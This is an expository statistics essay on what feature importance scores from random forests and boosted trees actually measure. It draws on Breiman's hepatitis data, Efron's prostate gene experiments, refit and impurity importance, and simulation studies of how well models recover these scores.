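# Feature Importance Rankings from Ensemble Models: Explanations of the Model or Associations in the Data?

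## What is a feature importance ranking, and what could it be about?

A feature importance ranking lists the input variables of a predictive model, called features, in order of a score for how much each one matters. A feature might be a patient's age or the activity of a gene. Rankings are most common with tree ensembles, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, and standard software libraries compute one for a trained ensemble with almost no extra effort. Some people read the ranking as an account of how the model reaches its predictions, some as a summary of which features are associated with the outcome, and some as a list of causes. A ranking can be correct under one reading and wrong under another, and much of the confusion about importance scores arises because people don't say which reading they mean.

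An early example comes from *Statistical Modeling* (2001) by Leo Breiman, the statistician who gave random forests their standard form. Breiman used the records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 features for each patient. Predicting survival for everyone would be wrong 20.6 percent of the time. Logistic regression, a standard method in medicine that turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability, had an error rate of 17.4 percent, and a random forest had one of 12.3 percent. In a group of 155, those rates correspond to roughly 32, 27 and 19 mistakes, so the forest's lead over logistic regression is about eight patients, though Breiman averaged over 100 random divisions of the data.

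The two methods also ranked different features highest. Logistic regression's largest standardized coefficients were for variables 7 (loss of appetite) and 11 (spider-shaped blood vessels on the skin), while the forest's importance scores were highest for variables 12 (ascites, or fluid in the abdomen) and 17 (albumin, a protein that the liver makes). These are Breiman's numbers, which are one lower than those in the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Hepatitis* (1988) because its variable list counts the outcome as number 1.

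Breiman then ran the forest on only its top two features, ascites and albumin. Each by itself gave an error of 14.3 percent, and using both did no better. The two are highly correlated, and he concluded that either one supplies nearly all of the predictive power. Logistic regression, restricted to its own top two features, got 22.9 percent of cases wrong, which is worse than predicting survival for everyone.

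This also explained an earlier result. In 1983 Persi Diaconis and Bradley Efron resampled the same data 500 times and selected the important variables afresh each time. None of the four variables from the original medical analysis was selected in more than 60 percent of the samples, and they advised against taking those variables too seriously. Breiman concluded that ascites and albumin can substitute for each other, so a model that includes one tends to leave out the other.

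So both features are important by the forest's score, but a model that has one of them gains nothing from the other. Whether that is a problem depends on what the score describes, and to answer that we need to know something about how a forest works.

### How a tree ensemble makes a prediction

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. Efron (2020), in *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution*, grows one from 11 measurements taken at entry on 812 very sick newborns at an African facility, 207 of whom died. The program starts with all the babies in one group, tries every feature and threshold, and splits the group in two using the combination that best separates the deaths from the survivals. In this tree, the first split used a marker of airway blockage, with a threshold of 0.6654 on a standardized scale. The program then looks for the best split within each new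 group, and continues until the groups are very small or nearly uniform. The best split is usually the one that most reduces impurity, a measure of how mixed the outcomes in a group are. When the outcome is a number, the measure is squared error.

Efron's tree sorted the babies into eight groups. In one group of 412 babies, 5 percent died, and in another group of 41, all died. A new baby's measurements answer the tree's questions and so place the baby in one of the eight groups. The tree predicts death if that group's death rate is above the overall rate of 25.5 percent.

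A single tree is easy to read but is not a very good predictor. Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, combines many trees and adds randomness in two ways. Each tree is grown on its own bootstrap sample, which is as large as the original data and drawn from it at random with replacement, so some cases appear several times and about a third do not appear at all. Each split can use only a few features, drawn at random for that split; a common number is the square root of the number available. The trees then vote on the class, or, if the outcome is a number, the forest averages their outputs. For the newborns this hardly helped, since a forest of 501 trees had an error of about 17 percent, against 18 for the single tree. The gain is often much larger. On a letter-recognition task in Breiman's essay, a single tree got 12.4 percent of cases wrong and a forest 3.4 percent.

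Limiting the candidates looks perverse, because it often stops a tree from using the best split. The purpose is to make the trees differ from one another. Breiman proved an upper bound on the forest's error rate:

error ≤ ρ(1 − s²) / s²

Here s is the strength of the trees, the average margin by which the share of votes for the right class exceeds the share for the wrong class with the most votes. ρ is the average correlation between the trees' individual margins. The bound is lower when the trees are stronger or less correlated. Breiman thought the bound was probably loose and used it mainly as a guide.

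The random draw also affects rankings. If two features carry much the same information, a tree that can choose from all the features will tend to split on the slightly better one. In a forest, the other feature can be used whenever the better one is missing from the draw. Ascites and albumin can therefore both contribute a lot to the same forest's predictions, even though one of them would have been enough.

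The cases left out of a tree's bootstrap sample are its out-of-bag cases. The tree did not train on them, so they can serve as a test set without the need for separate data. To estimate the forest's error, the program collects votes on each case only from the trees that did not train on it. To compute Breiman's importance scores, the program shuffles one feature's values among the out-of-bag cases and records how much the error rises.

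Boosting, the other common way to build a tree ensemble, grows trees in sequence, each time adding the tree that most improves the fit of the ensemble so far. The prediction is a weighted sum Σ wₖfₖ(x), where fₖ is the k-th tree and wₖ its weight. Adaboost, an early version, puts more weight on the training cases that the latest tree got wrong. The trees can be as small as a single split. Efron boosted such "stumps", each barely better than guessing, to tell prostate cancer patients from healthy men, and after 400 steps the ensemble misclassified two of the 51 men in the test set. Basic boosting uses no bootstrap samples and so has no out-of-bag cases, which means that estimating its error requires a separate test set or cross-validation.

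Whichever way the trees came about, the finished ensemble is a single rule from inputs to predictions. That rule is the fitted function.

### The model, the population and the causes

A ranking could describe the fitted function's functional dependence on each feature. A function depends on a feature in this sense if changing the feature while holding all other inputs fixed changes the output. This is a property of the software, so anyone with access to the software can check it, whether or not the model predicts well.

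A ranking could also describe statistical relations in the population the data came from. A feature has a marginal association with the outcome if it carries information about the outcome on its own, and a conditional association if it carries information beyond what the other features already give. In the hepatitis data, both ascites and albumin have a clear marginal association with death. Breiman's error rates suggest that neither adds much to the other, though an error rate is a coarse measure and could miss a small contribution.

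Finally, a ranking could describe the causal process that produced the outcome. A feature has a causal effect if changing it in the world would change the outcome, and a feature can predict well without having one. In another example from *Random Forests*, Breiman predicted the party of 435 members of Congress from their votes on 16 issues. The forest's error tripled when he scrambled the votes on one issue, and predicting from that issue alone gave an error of 4.3 percent, about the same as using all 16. This doesn't imply that a member who had voted the other way would have changed party, since party more plausibly influences votes.

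Even when a model is accurate, a feature's importance to the model can differ from its association with the outcome in the population. Mentch and Hooker (2021), in *Bridging Breiman's Brook*, show that adding columns of noise to the training data can make a forest more accurate, especially when the outcome is itself very noisy. By construction, these columns add no information about the outcome beyond what the original features provide, so they have no conditional association with it. Yet a test of whether the model predicts better with the extra columns will correctly come out positive. They argue that one can reasonably measure a property of the algorithm or a property of the world, but not by the same methods.

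Efron's prostate data, which cover 102 men and 6,033 genes, illustrate a similar point with real features. A forest trained on half of the men misclassified one of the other 51. It used 348 genes, and gene 1031 had the highest importance score. Efron removed that gene and trained again, and the new forest made no errors. He then removed all 348 genes, and a forest built from 364 different ones also made no errors. The scores were an adequate record of what the original forest had used, but they were a poor guide to which genes matter in prostate cancer, because accurate prediction needed none of those genes in particular. Efron concluded that the scores could not be used for what he calls attribution, which means assigning significance to individual predictors.

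It is also unclear which population a ranking would describe. When Efron trained the forest on the men with the lowest ID numbers and tested it on those with the highest, the error rose from 2 percent to 24 percent. He suspected that the study's methods had changed gradually over time. If so, some of the associations the forest learned came from how the study was run during one period, not from prostate cancer.

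### Breiman's two black boxes

This ambiguity is not new. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman graded single trees A+ for interpretability and forests F, because nobody can follow how 100 trees arrive at a vote. He described both nature and the forest as black boxes. Nature turns inputs into outcomes by some unknown mechanism, and he thought the forest "only slightly less inscrutable". He argued that if the forest reproduces nature's outputs accurately, we can study the forest to learn how the features relate to the outcome. He wrote that the goal is "not interpretability, but accurate information", and he did not offer importance scores there as a way to raise the forest's grade. On this view, the hepatitis ranking is information about hepatitis.

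*Random Forests*, published the same year, uses the scores for a different purpose. Breiman presents them under the heading "Exploring the random forest mechanism", as a first step toward understanding the forest, which he describes as a black box. Even there, his aim is somewhat ambiguous. He wants to know which interaction of variables provides the predictive accuracy in, for example, a medical experiment, and that could be a question about the forest or about the patients.

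In a comment printed with Breiman's essay, Efron asked in what sense variables 12, 17 or 19 were "important" or "not important". Breiman replied that the question had puzzled him on and off for quite a while, and that importance "does not yet have a satisfactory theoretical definition". His working definition was that a variable might count as important if deleting it seriously harms predictive accuracy. He saw a problem with this, since deleting one of two highly correlated variables does no harm. He considered it an advantage that the forest's score picks out both, but this is a defect for a reader who wants to know about conditional association.

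Breiman's argument uses accuracy to connect the two boxes. The better a model predicts, the more he was willing to trust the variables it ranks as important. Accuracy does seem to matter, since we can learn little about the outcome from a model that barely beats a constant guess. But it is not enough, because the noise columns and the prostate genes both come from accurate models, and in both cases the inference from model to world fails.

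Applied papers still switch between the readings, sometimes within a paragraph. *Towards Uncovering Dark Matter Effects on Neutron Star Properties* (2024), by Prashant Thakur, Tuhin Malik and Tarun Kumar Jha, uses a random forest to tell simulated neutron stars that contain dark matter from those that do not. Its 15 features are five masses, five radii, and five values of tidal deformability, which is how easily another body's gravity distorts the star. The radii dominate the ranking. The three physicists identify the score as the mean decrease in impurity, which is calculated from the splits of the trained forest, but then explain it as the loss of precision when a feature is removed from the model, which is a different calculation. They add that it shows each feature's impact on "the model's decision-making process". In the conclusion, they use the ranking to advise astronomers, describing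 radius measurements as "very promising indicators" of dark matter.

Thakur (2025) uses even looser wording in the doctoral thesis that followed, *Feasibility of Dark Matter in Neutron Stars*. He writes that permutation importance, the shuffling method, helps one understand a feature's importance "in the context of all other features", which sounds like conditional association. He also recommends importance scores for interpreting "the model and the underlying relationships in the data", as if the two were the same. The chart in his results shows impurity scores, not permutation scores.

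The advice about radii may well be sound, at least for stars that resemble the simulated ones. The best evidence for it is a comparison of two forests rather than the ranking, because the comparison bears directly on whether tidal deformability adds anything to mass and radius. Thakur and his colleagues also trained a forest without the tidal deformabilities, and it missed 17.8 percent of the dark-matter stars, compared with 17.1 percent for the forest that had them.

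### A running example

It helps to have a case in which the right answers are known in advance. Let the outcome be

Y = X1 + ε

where ε is independent noise with variance 1. X1 and X2 both have a standard normal distribution, and the correlation between them is 0.9. The fitted function simply returns X1. No function of the two features can predict better, and its average squared error is 1, which is the variance of the noise.

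A real forest would not be this simple. With one random candidate feature at each split, about half of its splits would have to use X2. The example is deliberately simple so that if a ranking of X1 and X2 looks odd, the cause must be the importance measure and not an accident of training.

The fitted function depends on X1 but not on X2, since changing X2 never changes the prediction. Both features have a marginal association with Y, with correlations of about 0.71 for X1 and 0.64 for X2, so they look almost equally informative when examined one at a time. Their conditional associations with Y are quite different. X2 adds no information about Y once X1 is known, but X1 adds some once X2 is known, because X2 leaves 19 percent of the variance of X1 unexplained.

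The set-up does not determine the causal effects. X1 may cause Y, but the same data would arise if X1 were an exact measure of some other quantity, not in the data, that causes Y. In that case, changing X1 would not change Y. An importance score of zero for X2 would be correct as a statement about the fitted function or about conditional association, but false as a statement about marginal association.

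## What does it mean for a feature to matter given the other features?

In the running example, X2 predicts Y fairly well by itself but adds nothing once we know X1. We can express both facts as reductions in prediction error. Let R(S) be the lowest average squared error that any prediction rule can reach using only the features in the set S. Statisticians call this the risk. With no features at all, the best rule predicts the average outcome for everyone, so the risk equals the variance of Y. Two scores for a feature j follow:

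importance alone = R(no features) − R(j only)

refit importance = R(all features except j) − R(all features)

*Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) calls these marginal and conditional importance. *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026), which describes a software package for importance scores, calls the corresponding procedures leave-one-covariate-in and leave-one-covariate-out. Nobody knows R for real data, so an analyst trains a model on each set of features and compares the models' errors on cases held back from training. Refit importance therefore compares two models and is not a property of either one, which limits what it can explain about a particular trained ensemble.

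In the running example, the variance of Y is 2, of which 1 comes from X1 and 1 from the noise. If we know X1, only the noise is left, so the risk is 1. If we know only X2, the best prediction is 0.9 × X2. This leaves 0.19 of the variance of X1 unexplained in addition to the noise, so the risk is 1.19. If we know both, the risk is 1, the same as with X1 alone.

| Feature | Importance alone | Refit importance |
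|---|---|---|
| X1 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1.19 − 1 = 0.19 |
| X2 | 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

Together the two features reduce the error by 1. The scores in the first column add up to 1.81, because both features get credit for the information they share, and the scores in the second column add up to only 0.19, because neither does. (Shapley values, which average over all the orders in which features could be added, are one way of dividing up the shared part.)

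### The same feature in different company

The refit importance of X1 is 1 − r², where r is the correlation between X1 and X2. It is 0.19 when r is 0.9, about 0.02 when r is 0.99, and zero when X2 is an exact copy of X1. The relation between X1 and Y is the same in all three cases, and so is the importance of X1 alone. Removing a feature from the dataset can also raise the importance of another. If r is 0.9 and someone deletes X1, the refit importance of X2 rises from 0 to 0.81.

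A feature's refit score depends on which other features are in the set. If a hospital starts recording a second, similar blood test, the first could fall from the top of the ranking to the bottom even though the patients and their disease have not changed.

A feature's score can also rise when other features are present. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) uses the exclusive-or function, where two features are independent coin flips and the outcome is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Two switches that control the same light work this way. Knowing the position of one switch leaves the light equally likely to be on or off, but knowing both tells you which it is. The variance of the outcome is 0.25, so each feature has an importance of 0 alone and a refit importance of 0.25. The refit scores add up to 0.5, twice the total reduction in error, because removing either feature eliminates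 the entire reduction. A ranking based on each feature's importance by itself would discard both switches. Impurity scores are also unreliable in this case because a tree picks its splits one at a time.

Redundancy and joint relevance can occur in the same dataset. In an example from Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, the outcome is the product of two independent standard normal features, Z and W, plus noise, and a third feature, Q, is correlated with Z. Each feature has zero importance alone. If the correlation between Q and Z is 0.9, the refit importance is 0.19 for Z, 1 for W and 0 for Q. Z and W play the same role in the formula, but W scores more than five times as high because the dataset contains no substitute for it.

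### Five senses of irrelevance

Raskutti and colleagues organize these distinctions by defining what it means for a feature not to matter. They borrow the idea from the null hypothesis in statistics, which specifies what the absence of an effect would look like, and call each definition a null importance. Their five main definitions are below, each applied to the running example.

| Sense | The feature is irrelevant if… | X1 | X2 |
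|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | changing it never changes the function's output | relevant | irrelevant |
| Marginal | it is independent of the outcome | relevant | relevant |
| Conditional | it is independent of the outcome given the other features | relevant | irrelevant |
| Risk-based | the best model without it is as accurate as the best model with it | relevant | irrelevant |
| Causal | setting it to another value would not change the distribution of the outcome | unknown | unknown |

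Whether X2 counts as important can matter a great deal in practice. Suppose X2 were a protected attribute, such as membership of an ethnic group measured on some scale. A lender could truthfully say that the model does not use X2, because the fitted function simply returns X1. But X1 has a correlation of 0.9 with X2, so the predictions do too. They would therefore fail demographic parity, a fairness criterion that requires predictions to be independent of the protected attribute. Raskutti and colleagues classify that criterion as a marginal null applied to the model's predictions.

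The functional and conditional verdicts agree in the table, but they don't always agree. Raskutti and colleagues prove that they do under two main conditions, along with some technical ones. The outcome must be exactly f(X), with no noise, and the other features must not determine the feature in question. If the feature still varies when the others are fixed, and the function depends on it, then the outcome will vary with it too, and with no noise this will be visible in the data. If the function does not depend on the feature, the outcome can't vary with it once the others are fixed.

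Without the second condition the two senses come apart. Let X1 and X2 be identical, and let

Y = X1/2 + X2/2.

X2 determines Y, so X1 adds no information about Y once X2 is known. By symmetry, X2 adds none once X1 is known, so both features are conditionally irrelevant. But the function depends on both, since f(0, 0) = 0 and f(2, 0) = 1. The input (2, 0) never occurs in the population, and a function that returned X1 alone would make the same prediction for every case that does, so we could not distinguish the two functions with any amount of data.

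Whether inputs that never occur should count depends on the purpose. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen define structural importance using only combinations that can arise in the population. That seems right for studying the population but wrong for testing software, because a user can type in (2, 0) and the program will return an answer.

The no-noise condition, which nearly all real data would fail, is stricter than necessary. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) shows that the two senses still agree if the noise is added to the function and is independent of the features, provided that no feature is an exact function of the others. The running example meets these conditions. The paper also repeats a counterexample in which the outcome is normally distributed with mean X1 and variance X2. The best prediction of the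 outcome is X1, so the prediction function ignores X2, even though X2 determines how far off the prediction is likely to be. Knowing X2 does not reduce the expected squared error, so its refit importance is zero. X2 would still be relevant to an insurer deciding how much money to hold in reserve.

Refit importance also depends on the kind of model. In another example from Raskutti and colleagues, X1 is spread evenly between −1 and 1, X2 is the square of X1, and Y equals X2. X2 is conditionally irrelevant because X1 determines it. A flexible model refit without X2 could learn to square X1, but a linear model cannot, so X2 has a large refit importance for linear models. We can read a zero refit score as conditional independence only if the class of models is rich enough to contain the true relationship and the measure of error responds to the whole distribution of the outcome, not just its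 average.

These agreement results concern the function that generates the outcome, or the best possible prediction function, not the function a forest learns. Reyero Lobo and colleagues expect training to filter out most uninformative features, and their experiments with forests, boosting and neural networks support this. But a trained forest can still rely on a feature it does not need. Burk and colleagues simulated 5,000 cases with four features, where y = 2x1 + x3 plus a little noise, and x2 had a correlation of 0.8 with x1. Training a random forest without x2 barely changed its error. Yet shuffling x2 in a forest trained on all four features raised the squared error by 0.15, compared with 0.00002 for the pure noise feature x4.

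### Removing genes from the prostate data

Efron's prostate cancer data show how extensive redundancy can be. As already described, Efron removed the top gene and, later, all 348 genes that the forest had used. Between those two steps, he removed the top-ranked genes in progressively larger batches and trained a new forest each time. At the end he also removed the 364 replacement genes, for a total of 712.

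| Genes removed | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 348 | 712 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors among 51 men | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

By this measure, the refit importance of the top gene is negative, surely by chance, since the forest made one mistake with it and none without it. When Efron repeated the original analysis on random divisions of the men, the forest usually made one or two errors and occasionally more, so all the results in the table are within ordinary variation. Strikingly, the errors show no trend as more genes are removed. When related features can substitute for one another, the usual remedy is to remove the whole group, but here removing even 712 genes did not obviously make the forest less accurate.

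Efron's explanation is that many genes are weakly correlated with the disease and that many different combinations of them predict it almost perfectly. He supports this with an idealized model of a gene study. In that model, accurate prediction is possible when the number of informative genes is around the square root of the number of uninformative ones, but identifying the informative genes requires the two numbers to be of the same order. A forest can therefore predict well even when no one can reliably identify the informative genes.

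When Efron tested the genes one at a time, 29 passed a conventional threshold for false discoveries. These genes have clear marginal associations with prostate cancer, but nothing in the table suggests that a forest needs any of them.

Counting errors among 51 men is a coarse test, because a forest's predictions could become much less certain without any more of them being wrong. Some of the interchangeable signal may also have come from the drift that Efron suspected in the study's methods. But neither limitation makes the ranking a list of genes that prediction requires.

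### How well can models recover these scores?

The exact scores so far have come from formulas, but an analyst has to estimate them. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tested how well this works in a simulation study published in November 2026. They were mainly interested in tabular foundation models, which are neural networks already trained on many other tables. These models read a new table's labeled rows as context and make predictions without further training. The study compared two of these models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, with three boosted tree programs and the elastic net, a form of linear regression that shrinks coefficients toward zero.

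The simulated tables had 200 or 1,000 rows and 10 or 50 features. Each feature had one of four roles:

- **Signals** affected the outcome.
- **Redundant partners** shared a signal's role, with the outcome depending on the average of the two.
- **Proxies** were correlated with a signal in most of the scenarios but had no effect of their own.
- **Nulls** were unrelated to everything and made up 60 percent of the features.

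The correlation within each pair was 0, 0.5 or 0.9. The outcome depended on the signals linearly, through a threshold, through a mix of curves, or only through products of pairs. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen ran each of the 48 resulting scenarios 50 times. Because they chose the distributions, they could calculate the true scores exactly. A proxy's true refit importance is always zero, for example, but its importance alone can be positive when it is correlated with its signal.

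They counted the features with a true score above zero, took that many from the top of each method's ranking, and recorded the share that were correct. An analyst with real data would not know how many features to take, so this test was easier than the real task.

| Score and type of outcome | TabPFN-3 | TabICLv2 | Boosted trees | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance alone, linear | 0.994 | 0.977 | 0.882–0.933 | 0.996 |
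| Importance alone, curves | 0.942 | 0.912 | 0.774–0.845 | 0.549 |
| Refit importance, linear | 0.977 | 0.985 | 0.939–0.954 | 0.995 |
| Refit importance, curves | 0.896 | 0.912 | 0.903–0.908 | 0.517 |
| Refit importance, products | 0.819 | 0.815 | 0.789–0.829 | 0.365 |

The foundation models did clearly better than boosted trees on importance alone. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen acknowledge that part of that lead may come from their design. They tuned the boosted trees on all the features and then reused the same settings, including the number of trees, for models with a single feature, which probably made those models overfit. The foundation models ordered the features somewhat better on refit importance, but they were no better at picking the right ones. In the products scenario with 1,000 rows, 50 features and a correlation of 0.9, they were worse at this, scoring 0.67 and 0.57 against an average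 of 0.75 for the boosted trees.

The products row is the most worrying for anyone who uses refit scores. About a fifth of the features picked were wrong, even though the correct number to pick was given in advance. For the boosted trees, 29 to 36 percent of the total score (ignoring signs) went to features whose true score was zero. The elastic net, which cannot represent products, did about as well as random picking. On importance alone, it came closest to the truth for these outcomes, but only because the true scores were all zero and it had found nothing to predict with.

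Raskutti and colleagues found a similar problem in their simulations, which used boosted trees and 18 features, 12 of them noise. In one dataset, the six real features came in highly correlated pairs, and both members of each pair affected the outcome. The refit scores for all six were too small to distinguish from the scores that the noise features received by chance. The method worked in a sense, since the true refit scores were close to zero, but a reader could not have used it to find the features that affected the outcome.

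Conversely, a feature can get a positive refit score without carrying any information. In the four-feature example from Burk and colleagues, the noise feature x4 had a refit score of 0.004, far below the 0.753 for x1 but above the 0.002 for x2. A significance test nevertheless gave x4 a p-value of about 10⁻³³. One likely cause is how forests choose splits. If the forest tries the square root of the number of features at each split, rounded down, it tries two features when there are four but only one when there are three. Removing any feature, even a useless one, would then change how the forest learns.

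Adding columns of noise can make a forest more accurate. In *Getting Better from Worse*, Mentch and Zhou (2020) found that with such columns even bagged trees, a simpler relative of the random forest, sometimes beat a well-tuned forest. They concluded that notions of importance based on improved accuracy "may be deeply flawed". That seems too strong as a general verdict, since the improvement is real, but a feature can have a positive refit score without containing information about the outcome. As a partial fix, Mentch and Hooker recommend shuffling the feature in the training data and training a second model on the result. Both models then have the same number of features, so the real feature is compared with a meaningless one instead of with its absence.

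They used this method to study when tree swallows migrate, with 25,727 birdwatching records from six wildlife refuges. The daily maximum temperature followed the calendar so closely that it seemed to add little predictive value beyond the date. So they replaced it with its difference from the six-year average for that day and place, and found strong evidence of an effect at four of the refuges. The change would make no difference to an ideal model, because either version can be calculated from the other using the date and place. But it helped a real tree ensemble pick up the signal, and shuffling no longer produced hot days in December. A low refit score can therefore reflect how the feature was coded.

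### Reading a low score

A refit score near zero means that the model can do about as well without the feature, not that the feature is unrelated to the outcome or that the trained model ignores it. Whether this is a fault in the score depends on the question being asked. The statisticians Isabella Verdinelli and Larry Wasserman regard the drop in importance caused by correlation as a distortion, and propose that a good measure should not be affected by it. By that standard, X1 in the running example should score 1 rather than 0.19, as it would if it were independent of X2.

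Reyero Lobo and colleagues disagree, using house prices as an example. The number of rooms and the floor area largely overlap, so someone who wants to know what each contributes uniquely should score both lower, while neighborhood may deserve a higher score because it adds something new. Lowering the scores makes little sense for someone who only wants useful predictors. This seems the better view, since each score correctly answers some practical question. A clinic deciding whether to pay for one more test on top of those it already runs needs the refit importance of that test. If it can afford only one test, it needs the importance of each test alone.

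Before dropping several low-scoring features, an analyst should refit the model with all of them removed and check the error. In the running example with an exact copy of X1, X1 and its copy each have a refit importance of zero, but removing both raises the error from 1 to 2.

Neither score is enough to determine whether a particular model uses a feature. Suppose a lender's model averages two nearly identical measures of income, as in the example where Y = X1/2 + X2/2. Each measure has a refit importance close to zero, and the lender could drop either one without losing much accuracy. But as long as both remain in the model, entering one of them two units too high will raise the model's prediction for the applicant by one unit.

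## What does impurity importance record?

Impurity importance needs only one trained ensemble and can be summed as the trees are grown, whereas refit importance requires training a new model for every feature. Zhou and Hooker (2019), in *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods*, note that impurity importance is the default score for almost every tree-based model in Python, including scikit-learn's random forests and boosted trees. If a paper reports importances from a forest without naming a method, they are probably impurity importances.

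### From splits to scores

Suppose that node t of a tree holds n_t of the n training cases, and let i(t) be its impurity. For a numerical outcome, this is the variance of the outcome within the node. For classes it is usually the Gini index, 1 − Σ p_c², where p_c is the share of cases in class c. (For a yes-or-no outcome coded as 1 and 0, the Gini index is exactly twice the variance.) A split that sends n_L cases to the left and n_R to the right lowers the impurity by

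Δ(t) = i(t) − (n_L/n_t) i(t_L) − (n_R/n_t) i(t_R)

The program chose this split because no other candidate gave a larger drop. To score feature j, it finds every node that splits on j, weights each drop by the share of training cases at the node, sums within each tree and averages over the T trees:

impurity importance of j = (1/T) Σ_trees Σ_{t splits on j} (n_t/n) Δ(t)

Many programs then rescale the scores to add up to 1. The calculation uses only the tree's training cases, and it never changes an input to see whether the output changes. Most of the problems with the score come from one of these two facts.

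### Two trees, one function

Let X1 and X2 be the two coin flips of the exclusive-or example, where the outcome has a variance of 0.25. If a tree splits on X1 first, both halves still contain equal numbers of zeros and ones, so the variance doesn't drop and X1 scores zero. The tree then splits each half on X2, which separates the outcomes perfectly. Each of these splits reduces the variance from 0.25 to zero for half of the cases, so X2 scores 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.25.

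| | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree that splits on X1 first | 0 | 0.25 |
| Tree that splits on X2 first | 0.25 | 0 |
| Average over equal numbers of both | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The two trees give the same output for every input, yet their rankings are opposite. Neither ranking describes the function well, because changing either feature always changes the output. A forest that draws its candidate features at random will contain both kinds of tree, and averaging their importances correctly gives the features equal importance.

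A milder version of this occurs with continuous features. Scornet (2020), in *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression*, studied an outcome proportional to the product of independent features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. With two features, either one can provide the first split, and the one that the tree splits second scores higher by about 8 percent of the variance that the features explain. When features interact, much of the gain may come lower in the tree, although people often assume that the splits near the top matter most.

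### What the scores add up to

In any tree, each drop is the impurity before a split minus the impurity after it. When we add up the drops, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the impurity at the top of the tree minus the impurity in the final groups. Scornet shows that the scores in a regression tree therefore add up to the variance of the outcome minus the tree's squared error on the training data. Dividing this total by the variance gives R², the share of variance explained.

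The harder question is how the total gets divided among the features. If the features are independent and their effects simply add up, there is only one sensible answer. Let

Y = m₁(X1) + m₂(X2) + … + noise

Scornet proves that with enough data, and with trees that stop splitting while their nodes are still large, the score of feature j approaches the variance of m_j(X_j). Every tree's score approaches the same limit, so averaging over trees only reduces random error. For a linear effect with coefficient α and a feature spread evenly between 0 and 1, the score approaches α²/12. In this setting the ranking fairly describes both the fitted function and the population.

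This result doesn't hold when features are correlated. In another of Scornet's models, X1 and X2 are correlated and each has a coefficient of 1. When the correlation is 0.75, X1 gets about 93 percent of the pair's total score in one valid tree and 7 percent in another. Splitting on X1 also captures much of what X2 would have contributed, so the feature used first gets most of the score. A third, independent feature is chosen for the first split only if its coefficient is more than 2. Scornet calls importance "intrinsically ill-defined" when features interact or depend on one another, and recommends averaging over many shallow trees.

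Averaging gives a more stable number, but it isn't obvious what that number estimates. Louppe, Wehenkel and colleagues, in *Understanding variable importances in forests of randomized trees*, found an exact answer for an idealized forest. All the features are categories, each split creates one branch per category, the program picks the feature for each split completely at random, and there is unlimited data. With p features, the score of feature m is then

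Σ_{k=0}^{p−1} 1/[C(p,k)(p−k)] Σ_{|B|=k} I(X_m; Y | B)

Here B is a set of k other features, C(p,k) is the number of ways to choose k features from p, and I(X_m; Y | B) is the reduction in impurity from learning X_m when we already know B. The formula averages this reduction over all sets of the same size and then gives every size equal weight. A feature scores zero only if it is uninformative in every combination, and adding irrelevant features does not change the other scores. Under some conditions, such scores are Shapley values, according to *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests* (2021).

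With two features, the formula gives each feature the average of its importance alone and its refit importance. If we round X1 and X2 in the running example to finely spaced categories, X1 scores (1 + 0.19)/2 = 0.595 and X2 scores (0.81 + 0)/2 = 0.405. But if the program can choose the better of the two features at each split, it always takes X1 first, which leaves no variation for X2 to explain.

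| How the forest chooses a feature | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.595 | 0.405 |
| Better of the two | 1 | 0 |

Both forests learn to return X1, so neither fitted function depends on X2. Changing a training option raised X2's importance from 0 to 0.405 without changing any prediction. Impurity importance can therefore be well above zero for a feature that doesn't affect the predictions. It can also be zero for a feature that does, as in the exclusive-or tree.

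A slightly weaker feature can lose credit to a stronger one, an effect Louppe and colleagues call masking. They demonstrated it with a seven-bar digital clock display, where the task is to identify the digit from the bars that are lit. The bars determine the digit, so trees can learn the task perfectly. With one randomly chosen candidate bar per split, the middle bar had slightly higher importance (0.543) than the upper right bar (0.532). With all seven bars as candidates, the middle bar scored only 0.412, below the upper right bar at 0.475. The top and bottom bars also switched order in the ranking.

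Correlation can raise or lower a feature's score. In Scornet's model, both correlated features push the outcome the same way, and averaged over the two trees described above, each scores 75 percent more than it would if they were independent. In the running example, X2 has no effect of its own, but it receives some of the importance that X1 would otherwise get.

### Noise and features with many values

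The theory so far assumes that nodes stay large. But forests often grow each tree until every final group is pure or contains a single case, because deep trees tend to predict well once averaged. Such a tree fits its training data perfectly, including the noise, and its scores add up to the entire variance of the outcome. In the running example, the total would be 2 instead of 1. Scornet advises never using impurity scores from fully grown trees.

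Features with more splits receive more of the extra variance. Agarwal, Kenney and colleagues (2023) show in *MDI+* that if the splits are fixed in advance, each split on a feature adds σ²/n to its score on average, where σ² is the variance of the noise. A fully grown tree with n cases has n − 1 splits, so together they add almost all of σ². Real trees also choose their splits to fit the same noisy data, which makes the problem worse.

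Leo Breiman and his co-authors noticed in 1984 that trees favor features with many possible splits. The best-known demonstration is *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* by Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), who simulated 120 cases with a yes-or-no outcome and five features. One feature was continuous and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. In the first experiment, none of the features was related to the outcome, so all five should have scored about the same. Across 1,000 runs, impurity importance strongly favored the continuous feature and those with many categories.

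In the second experiment, the two-category feature was informative. The outcome was positive 30 percent of the time in one category and 70 percent in the other, while the remaining features were still noise. Impurity importance did not distinguish the informative feature from the noise features, and the informative feature's average score was only slightly higher than when it was uninformative.

The bias arises much as false positives do in multiple testing. A feature with two categories can split a node in one way, one with four unordered categories in seven, and one with 20 in 524,287. The best of so many splits will usually look good by chance. Strobl and colleagues also found that bootstrap sampling adds to the bias, because repeating some cases and omitting others exaggerates chance associations.

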